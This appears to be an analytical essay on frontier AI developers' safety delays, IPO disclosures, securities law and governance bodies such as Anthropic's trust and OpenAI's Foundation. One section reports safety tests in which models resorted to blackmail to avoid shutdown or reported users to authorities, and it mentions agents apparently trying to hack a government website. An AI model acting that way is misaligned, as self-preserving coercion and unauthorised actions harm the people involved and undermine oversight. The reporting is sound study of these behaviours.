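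Anthropic also says it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety, alignment and security work is exempt. The wait should delay progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them one and a half times as fast, they would lose seven days' worth of work at the old pace during the wait, which they could make up in less than five days with the new model. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay progress by 20 to 30 days.

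Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and Amodei's essay does not mention anyone checking the 14 days. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's computing logs could check both the classification and the 14 days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had raised the same problem about earlier slowdowns. In September he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

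### When a few weeks matter

The table compares these delays with a hypothetical six-week lead over the nearest US rival and with the average US lead over China since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at seven months.

| Delay | Days lost | Share of a six-week lead | Share of a seven-month lead | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 5, in the example above | 11% | 2% | Nothing |
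| OpenAI's September pause | 11 | 26% | 5% | Only when OpenAI announced it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | About 15 to 45, if the November model replaced it | 36% to 107% | 7% to 21% | The date of the replacement |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 42 | At least 100% | At least 20% | A less exact statement to investors |
| Claude Mythos | About 120 | 286% | 56% | That it was not on general sale from April |

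Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told an interviewer that the United States cannot pause because China will not. Curi and colleagues quote his warning that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is a serious argument against a year-long pause but a weak one against an 11-day pause. The six-week delay would use only about a third of the US lead over China if that lead is four months, the low end of Epoch AI's range. The same delay could erase Anthropic's whole lead over OpenAI or Google.

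These percentages assume that each day of delay moves a release by a day and that rivals lose no time of their own. A fuller calculation is

new lead = old lead − (own delay × share that reaches the release) + rival's delay

Suppose a developer with a six-week lead postpones pretraining by six weeks, but makes up half the time by using the idle chips for other research. Its lead falls to three weeks. If its rival then loses two weeks to a pause of its own, the lead rises to five weeks.

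A delay hurts a developer most when a finished model is waiting and a competitor is about to launch, which was roughly OpenAI's position with GPT-6.1 Astra. It hurts less at the start of development, when the company can still sell improved versions of its existing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the month it had originally planned to begin pretraining its next model, so customers may not notice the postponement for some time.

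Faster research also increases the progress a developer gives up by waiting. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, so a six-week delay now forgoes about as much progress as a 12-week delay did before. If its rivals have sped up equally, a delay shortens Anthropic's lead by the same number of weeks as before, but each week represents a larger difference in capability.

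### The blackmail test

Anthropic's openness about Claude Opus 4 hurt the company's reputation more than its speed. In one test, which Goldman describes, Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails showing that a newer model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, the model often threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being shut down. In another test, it reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct.

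Anthropic published both results in May 2025 and launched the model with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Headlines about blackmail and scheming followed, and critics on social media said the results made people distrust the model and the company. Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other developers to disclose less.

Part of the unfairness was that other companies had not published the same test, so Anthropic took the blame for a fault that much of the industry shared. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one version, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail 96 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80 percent of the time. A rule requiring every developer to run and publish the same tests would remove most of this penalty for going first.

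The coverage did Anthropic no obvious commercial harm. The company later reported that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. Revenue might have grown faster without the coverage, but business customers do not seem to have left in large numbers.

The backlash cannot have caused the late or missing cards from Google and OpenAI that Goldman cites as signs of reticence, because those cases date from March and April 2025, before the backlash began. xAI released Grok 4 without a card that July, after the coverage, but there is no evidence that the two were connected.

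Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to publish bad news. They tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and released the results. Zvi considered many of the findings in OpenAI's card for Astra alarming. According to Condon, by late September 2026 the company had also published six reports of concerning behaviour, besides those about government websites, and had set up a process for disclosing more. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI might have found some of this hard to hide, since Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported that agents apparently belonging to the company had tried to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

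The fear that others would say less has not come true at the two companies with the most alarming results to report, at least judging by what they publish. It is harder to judge what they leave out without the kind of access that let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report.

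## What investors expect, and what a stock listing forces into the open

US securities law limits what a company can leave out of its disclosures, because people who buy its shares can sue if a disclosure misled them. A listing also brings in shareholders who have paid for expected growth. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and its filings show strong pressure both to disclose and to grow.

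### Computing bills and the need to grow

When Anthropic submitted its confidential draft in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but warned that the lead could be fleeting. Losing the lead would hurt Anthropic quickly because its newest models bring in most of its revenue and customers largely pay for what they use, while many of its computing costs are fixed. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned investors that slower-than-expected growth could strain its cash and make it more likely to default on financing agreements.

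Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company attributing the change to $5 billion spent on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. A developer can save money by reserving computing power years ahead, but then its business has to grow enough to use what it reserved.

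EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's compute commitments is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The first sum averages $194 million a day, while third-quarter revenue averaged $184 million a day. The other $381 billion due by the end of 2030 falls in the following 39 months, which is about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise 73 percent above its third-quarter rate to equal those payments.

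A delayed training run doesn't waste all this money, because the same chips can serve customers or run other experiments. Anthropic also held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). It expected to raise another $84.6 billion from its share sales at the middle of the original price range, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Together these would pay the first year's bills about three times over, so Anthropic can evidently afford to wait six weeks, though not to grow slowly for several years.

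### One set of contracts, several totals

Press estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. One reason is that the public prospectus of October 26 gave the total as "more than $" followed by a blank, as PPC Land's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) points out, so journalists calculated their own totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares the estimates from Reuters and MarketWatch, and UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) summarises Fortune's.

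| Figure | Basis | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, September 29, from a confidential draft | Expected spending over a decade, about 80% of it payable whatever happens |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Fortune, from the October filing | $417 billion in agreements with computing providers, plus $125 billion to $150 billion in reserved capacity |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch, October 26 | Firm and possible spending, under contracts with different terms |
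| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, November 2 | Purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, November 10 | The same, updated |

The lowest figure is $475 billion over the next decade, which The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) attributes to the Wall Street Journal.

Even Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion depends on what counts as a commitment. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes that the table of contractual obligations in the November 2 filing came to only $320 billion. The other $575 billion presumably consists of leases that had not started and contracts signed after the quarter ended. According to Infobae, about $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as financing and permits, or on cancellable contracts. Subtracting that leaves about $682 billion in firm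 commitments. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount, which it left out of the total. Including them would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

The firm part matters most for a decision to slow down. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276 billion even if it doesn't use the capacity, and it can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. It can end its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice from March. Those contracts cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A developer that wanted to be able to slow down would sign more contracts like the SpaceX ones, and would probably pay more for them.

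### Money with conditions

Investors can also press for speed through the terms of their funding. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year. So while OpenAI was negotiating with the two state attorneys general who could challenge the plan, it stood to lose up to $20 billion if it missed the deadline. It finished restructuring that October. The condition became public because SoftBank, which is listed in Tokyo, announced it.

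Anthropic's backers also set conditions. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent for equipment. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9 to 13 percent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price. If Anthropic had drawn the full amount, the higher rate would cost it an extra $1.7 billion in the first year. The discount would also give Broadcom about 18 percent more shares than conversion at the market price would.

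Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out those targets, so outsiders know that the company could lose funding if it grows too slowly, but not how slow is too slow. Neither condition mentions safety or forbids a delay, but an executive deciding whether to hold back a finished model near the end of a weak quarter would have to consider both.

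### What securities law makes a company tell

American disclosure rules depend on whether a fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it ruled that for events that may never happen, courts must weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter, so a small chance of a very expensive accident can be material.

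A company selling shares must describe its material risks under the heading "risk factors". Warning that something might happen is not always enough if it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. After the flaw became public, shareholders sued. A federal appeals court let the main claims proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million, a rare example of a technology company losing money over a decision to keep quiet.

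Anthropic's lawyers seem to have learned from cases like this. The company begins the first risk factor in its prospectus by disclosing that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in misaligned ways, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

Liability is strictest for the prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material falsehood or misleading omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable unless they investigated properly. For later statements, such as a chief executive's essay, investors generally have to prove intent or recklessness. A claim about safety testing is therefore better evidence in a prospectus than in a blog post.

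After listing, a company must publish quarterly and annual reports and announce certain events within days. It must also follow Regulation FD, the fair-disclosure rule, which bars executives from giving material news to favoured analysts or shareholders first. If executives deliberately share such news with them, the company must publish it at the same time. The rule exempts disclosures to people who have agreed to keep the information confidential, so a developer can still show an unreleased model to METR under such an agreement. But if the developer privately told a large shareholder that it had postponed the model, it could break the rule.

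Listed companies can still keep much private. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence, even if another rule required the company to disclose the information. They have to point to a statement that the silence made misleading. No rule requires a developer to announce each training run or explain why it shelved a model. Companies can also redact contract terms that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial. Anthropic redacted Google's revenue targets under that rule, although the targets help determine when slower growth would cost it money.

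The listing process includes a period of restricted disclosure. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company can submit drafts confidentially, but must publish its prospectus and all the earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic's June 1 announcement of its draft was only two short paragraphs long. The company filed publicly on October 26 and set a price range 15 days later, on November 10. The regulator's staff comment privately on the drafts and later publish the correspondence. Supporters of confidential inspection followed by publication want a similar process for safety decisions, but the regulator's staff check whether disclosures are complete, not whether the business is safe.

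### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Securities law protects people who buy shares, and Anthropic's prospectus describes danger from their point of view. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that models might develop faster than the company can protect against them. The listed consequences are safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to Anthropic's reputation, which "could adversely affect our business".

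Shareholders can lose only what they invested. In a company worth $1.5 trillion, a one percent chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $15 billion. If the same event killed everyone on Earth, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, as in Barnes's example. Even at $1 million a life, that is $80 trillion, more than 5,000 times the shareholders' loss. A disclosure that is adequate for pricing the shares may therefore tell readers far too little to judge whether the company should take the risk.

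Insurance doesn't close this gap. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If an accident were large enough, the people harmed would bear the loss themselves.

The law does make companies disclose some facts that outsiders would otherwise not know. Anthropic told investors that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including developers who train models on Claude's answers. But it didn't have to describe any particular release decision. It warned that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may get them wrong. That warning covers the legal risk without revealing who objected to a release or why the company overruled them.

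The regulator also does not vouch for what a company chooses to disclose. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anthropic also states there that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This warned buyers that the company might put other aims ahead of their returns.

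### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Length is a poor measure of candour, because every extra warning also helps the company defend itself in court. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Anthropic has conflicting reasons to warn and to reassure investors, who can sue over a missing risk but may not buy if the risks sound too serious.

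EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and might affect its revenue growth. Executives often claim in speeches that safety and commercial success go together, but Anthropic described the trade-off more plainly in its prospectus, where the legal penalty for exaggerating is highest.

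Anthropic also warned that its public positions could provoke political retaliation. According to Newsbeast, a Greek news site citing Politico, this could include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect staff. Anthropic had reason to worry. In February 2026, after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Release dates don't reflect this risk of openness, which a developer can avoid only by keeping its views to itself.

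The third warning concerns recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic presents as both a danger and a selling point. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding shares, since April. Anthropic told investors that this use was "continuously accelerating our pace of development" and strengthening its lead. Mowshowitz reads this as the core of the business plan and says the company claims it will lose to rivals without it. If so, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would restrict the process that investors paid for. He would presumably defend it to shareholders by pointing out that it would bind every rival too.

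Anthropic's November 2 amendment was more specific, adding that "we may imminently meet" its safety framework's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR published its estimate of the speed-up only three days later, so Anthropic may have wanted to get ahead of that report. Still, the company's duty to shareholders gave it a strong legal reason to add the sentence, because leaving out what its internal estimates showed could have made the rest of the section misleading. The disclosure also gave the public useful information about safety.

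The same was true of the training delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported it in October, along with Anthropic's warning that such delays could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei's essay came five weeks after the filing. Anyone could read the prospectus, so investors had no private access to the news, but few people outside finance read prospectuses. According to the essay, training was originally due to start in November, after the filing, so the filing described either a decision to miss that date or an earlier delay.

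### The share price and the index funds

Investors could not trade Anthropic's shares when the prospectus appeared, so there is no clear measure of how they reacted to its warnings. Prediction markets on the company's value fell about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue, according to Mowshowitz, but that was a reaction to slower growth. Before the price range came out, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reported talk of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. The top of the range implied about $1.4 trillion, including shares not yet issued. The quarterly loss, the warnings and the state of the market could each have contributed to the lower valuation.

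| Date | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| November 10 | Anthropic sets a price range | $70 to $78 |
| November 19 | Trading begins after a sale at $83 | Closes at $97.17, after opening about 34% above the sale price |
| November 20 | Second day of trading | Closes at $88.91 |
| November 24 | Price falls below the sale price | Under $83 |
| November 30 | Amodei publishes his essay on the delay | Up 8% to $99 during the day |

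The first-day figures are from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, and those for the next few days are from finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Joining the S&P 500?* (2026). HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported the rise on November 30. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay. An 8 percent rise added roughly $95 billion to $130 billion to Anthropic's value, depending on which shares one counts, which is about six to eight times its third-quarter revenue. A six-week postponement that the company had already at least partly disclosed is unlikely to be worth that much.

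Index funds were also buying. They hold whatever shares are in an index, regardless of price, and MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on November 30, the day of the essay. Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds would need about 28 percent of the shares on offer, worth roughly $19 billion. Other investors tend to buy in advance because they know the funds will have to buy. Only about 6 percent of Anthropic's shares were on sale, so a given amount of buying could move the price more than usual.

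Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle For Nasdaq* reports that Morningstar expected a smaller effect on the indexes themselves, with the shares starting at a modest weight and some index providers waiting until December. That leaves MSCI as the main known source of forced buying on November 30, but nobody has published how much of the rise that buying explains. A fair test would compare Anthropic with similar companies on a day when it announced a new delay and no index was adding its shares.

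### OpenAI, Alphabet and SpaceX

Rivals face different duties, partly because of their legal status and partly because of their size.

| Company | Status | What it must publish | What it can more easily leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Quarterly results, material contracts and risks | Reasons for individual model decisions |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft in June 2026, listing since postponed | No regular reports to the public | Results, computing contracts and investors' conditions |
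| Alphabet | Listed | The same as Anthropic, for the whole group | Gemini delays that are small beside search and advertising |
| SpaceX | Listed since June 2026 | The same as Anthropic, for rockets, satellites and AI together | Problems at xAI that are small beside the rest |

Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026) reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially. As a private company, OpenAI still cannot legally deceive the people who buy its shares, but it can give them information that the public never sees. Anthropic's rivals can now read its margins and the names of its main suppliers without revealing their own in the same detail, so the listing puts Anthropic at a disadvantage for now.

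Alphabet has had to publish accounts for more than two decades, but readers learn less about its AI decisions from them than they might expect. If a safety problem delayed a new model and cost its developer $2 billion, that would be about 3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but only half a percent of the roughly $400 billion that Alphabet took in during 2025. Anthropic would probably have to tell investors about the delay, while Alphabet could reasonably decide it was immaterial, even though it could be just as important to the public in both cases.

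A private company's contracts can still become public if its partners are listed. Before Anthropic filed publicly, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* pieced together many of Anthropic's contracts from other companies' documents. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, disclosed a contract with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month. But a reported $6.8 billion deal with the cloud company CoreWeave appeared only in a press release, not in any of CoreWeave's filings with the regulator. Such disclosures show how much computing power a developer has bought, which helps rivals estimate its plans, but not how carefully the developer will use it.

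### Do investors reward caution?

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises Amodei's argument that safety work also sells, because businesses want models they can understand and control. Anthropic's growth is consistent with that, and investors bought its shares above the planned price range despite 93 pages of warnings, a disclosed delay and a known dispute with the Pentagon. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (itbb) cites that dispute as a reason to reject the charge of hypocrisy, because the company has accepted real and continuing losses for a safety position. The essay asks whether it will keep doing so under public shareholders.

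Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* takes the opposite view. Anthropic made a binding safety commitment when the company was valued at $4 billion, kept it at $183 billion, and removed it at $380 billion. The blog doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change, and the dates cannot show that it did, because Anthropic's value rose almost continuously and any late change would have come at a high valuation.

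The funding contracts are better evidence than either the share price or those dates, because investors and lenders used them to set out in advance what they would not accept. Broadcom's terms get worse when revenue falls short, whatever the reason, and no published exception covers a company that missed its target by holding back a dangerous model. Investors who buy shares can be more patient, but so far they have had to tolerate only a delay of weeks, at a company whose quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. That supports the view that they accept caution when it loses them little money. It is unknown whether they would accept a delay that lost the company a year's growth. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the question is one of governance, with "potentially societal consequences".

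## Can boards, trusts and charters stand in for public scrutiny?

Anthropic and OpenAI each give a separate body power over the company's directors, and expect it to put the public's interests ahead of shareholders' returns. If this works, most strategic decisions could stay private, because the body could block the bad ones. It could read an entire board memo, including the training method and the name of any employee who objected, and stop a reckless release without telling rivals anything.

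To stand in for public scrutiny, a board or trust would have to hear about a decision in time to influence it, and prevail even when executives, staff and investors all want to go ahead. Outsiders would also need some sign that it was doing its job, because otherwise they would still be relying on the company's word.

### What the law asks of directors

Directors of a conventional Delaware company have wide discretion but cannot openly put a mission ahead of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled that the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, could not run a for-profit company with the declared aim of not maximising its value. Since 2013, Delaware has offered more freedom through the public benefit corporation, the legal form that Anthropic and OpenAI both use. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders'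 returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in the charter, as Anthropic described in its prospectus.

The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. Suppose a board could release a model now and earn $3 billion, or wait two months for more safety tests. Either choice would satisfy the law if the directors had studied the evidence, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could approve. The duty therefore protects a board that wants to wait, but does little to push a board to wait. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

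The protection matters most when someone offers to buy the company. The Associated Press article cites Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter as an example of how profit and the public good can conflict. Twitter was a conventional company, so once its board decided to sell for cash, the directors had a duty to get shareholders a good price. The directors of a public benefit corporation could reject the highest bidder if they thought it would use the technology dangerously.

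Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. People harmed by a model might have other legal claims, but they cannot ask a court to make the directors weigh their interests properly. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), so shareholders would have needed $19.3 billion of stock to sue. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. The November listing made a lawsuit possible for many more investors, although they would still struggle to win under a standard so lenient to directors.

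A public benefit corporation also has to report very little about its mission. Delaware requires it to send shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The company chooses the standards it reports against and, unless its charter says otherwise, doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, notes that Anthropic doesn't have to file the yearly public documents that US tax authorities require of nonprofits. He found its earlier charters only because someone had obtained copies from the state and shared them online. The charters show that Anthropic's stated purpose in 2021 was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that the company later changed it to humanity's long-term benefit.

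### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's public benefit corporation status as a baseline, because the law lets directors consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to supply some of that accountability. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

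NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that the prospectus gives the trust no direct power to delay a release or dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees thought a planned release was reckless, they could urge the directors they had elected to stop it, and replace any who refused. The new directors could then vote to delay the release or dismiss the chief executive. This might take weeks, and the directors owe their duties to the company, so they could disagree with the trustees. The trust is therefore better suited to changing a company's general direction than to stopping an imminent launch.

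The trust also took a long time to gain its majority, and then lost it within six weeks. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, followed the changes through public announcements. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of its seven-member board. One of them, Jay Kreps, left on May 22. By Kingston's count, the board then had three trust appointees and three other directors. Kingston was unsure who the fourth appointee had been. He first thought it was Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but later decided it was more likely Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. A careful outsider evidently could not tell from the announcements whether the independent majority included one of the company's own executives.

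One of the seven seats was still vacant in late September, when Anthropic was asking shareholders to give its founders more power. If Kingston's count is right, the trust's appointees did not have a majority at that time, but the other three directors could not have won a majority vote without at least one of them.

The trustees have changed too. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* described a trust of five members in December 2023, including Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment. By mid-2026 it had only three: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thinks they are well placed to judge AI's effects on foreign policy and the economy, but less well placed to judge whether people could lose control of it. Mowshowitz calls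 the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers, but they may find it hard to overrule Anthropic's own experts on a technical question.

### The founders' share

Anthropic's first confidential draft prospectus contained no special share for the founders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares the seven drafts. A later draft added a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The seven founders hold it through a company of their own and decide by majority how to vote. If they deadlock, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the other shareholders. The share has no expiry date, but Business Standard reports that it lasts only while at least three founders keep a minimum stake.

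The founders therefore decide who fills the seats that the trust doesn't control, and can defeat any shareholder proposal. This lets them protect a costly safety decision from investors who want faster growth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic's warning that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. But the share protects the founders just as well if they make a reckless decision. In that case the trust would be the main check inside the company, so its independence from them would matter a great deal.

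That independence is limited because the trust's original design let a large majority of shareholders change it without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who worked on the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic did not publish the voting thresholds, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that nobody had shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported the thresholds from a charter obtained from Delaware, but its author remained worried.

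After reading Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive their own class of shares, which carry voting rights only on limited matters. This arrangement could help if the trustees made a serious mistake, because safety-minded staff would have a say. But those employees also own company stock, so a long delay could cost them a lot of money. The trust is weakest when founders and staff agree that a model is safe enough and the trustees disagree.

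### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its main duty to the mission, so it could legally have closed the business if the mission required it. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the business has been a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of it, and Microsoft owns about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them.

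The attorneys general of Delaware and California had authority over the restructuring because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made several commitments. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can order further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about major governance changes.

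On paper, this is a stronger duty than Anthropic's directors have, but someone has to decide which questions are safety questions. Choosing between an October and a December launch affects both risk and revenue, and a board that wanted to consider revenue could call the choice a commercial question.

The other weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. Whitehead notes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that many of them joined after Altman's return in 2023. Directors are unlikely to remove themselves for neglecting the mission. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair of the safety committee, would not sit on the company's board. Those directors could object, but the others would outvote them.

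### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a conventional company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. Its internal councils review safety but answer to the company's management. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) includes Google with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that promise to benefit humanity, but Google has no separate body to hold it to that promise.

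When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members Google never named. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. That structure could have been the best test of a body meant to protect a mission inside a large company. The failed talks show that a parent company can refuse to give up control.

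xAI had a legal duty to consider the public and gave it up. It started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped that status in May 2024, without announcing it. It now belongs to SpaceX, where, according to Whitehead, Musk has a clear majority of the votes and can do without an independent board. The table compares the four.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who could enforce the mission from outside |
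|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses a majority; the founders' share decides the rest | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |
| OpenAI | The Foundation, whose board overlaps with the company's | Two attorneys general; shareholders with 2 percent |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its two founders | Nobody, since Alphabet has no legal duty to the mission |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, mainly Musk | Nobody, since xAI dropped its legal duty |

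### Five days in November 2023

Whitehead also notes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. A structure's record under pressure is better evidence of whether it works than its design is, and the hardest test so far was the attempt by OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss Altman. Four of the six board members, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, voted to remove him, as the bylaws allowed. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman.

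| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 17 | The board dismisses Altman and says he was not "consistently candid" with it; Brockman resigns |
| November 18 | Investors press for Altman's return, and the board discusses it |
| November 19 | Talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear as chief executive |
| November 20 | Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs; 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave |
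| November 21–22 | The board agrees to Altman's return, and most of its members leave |

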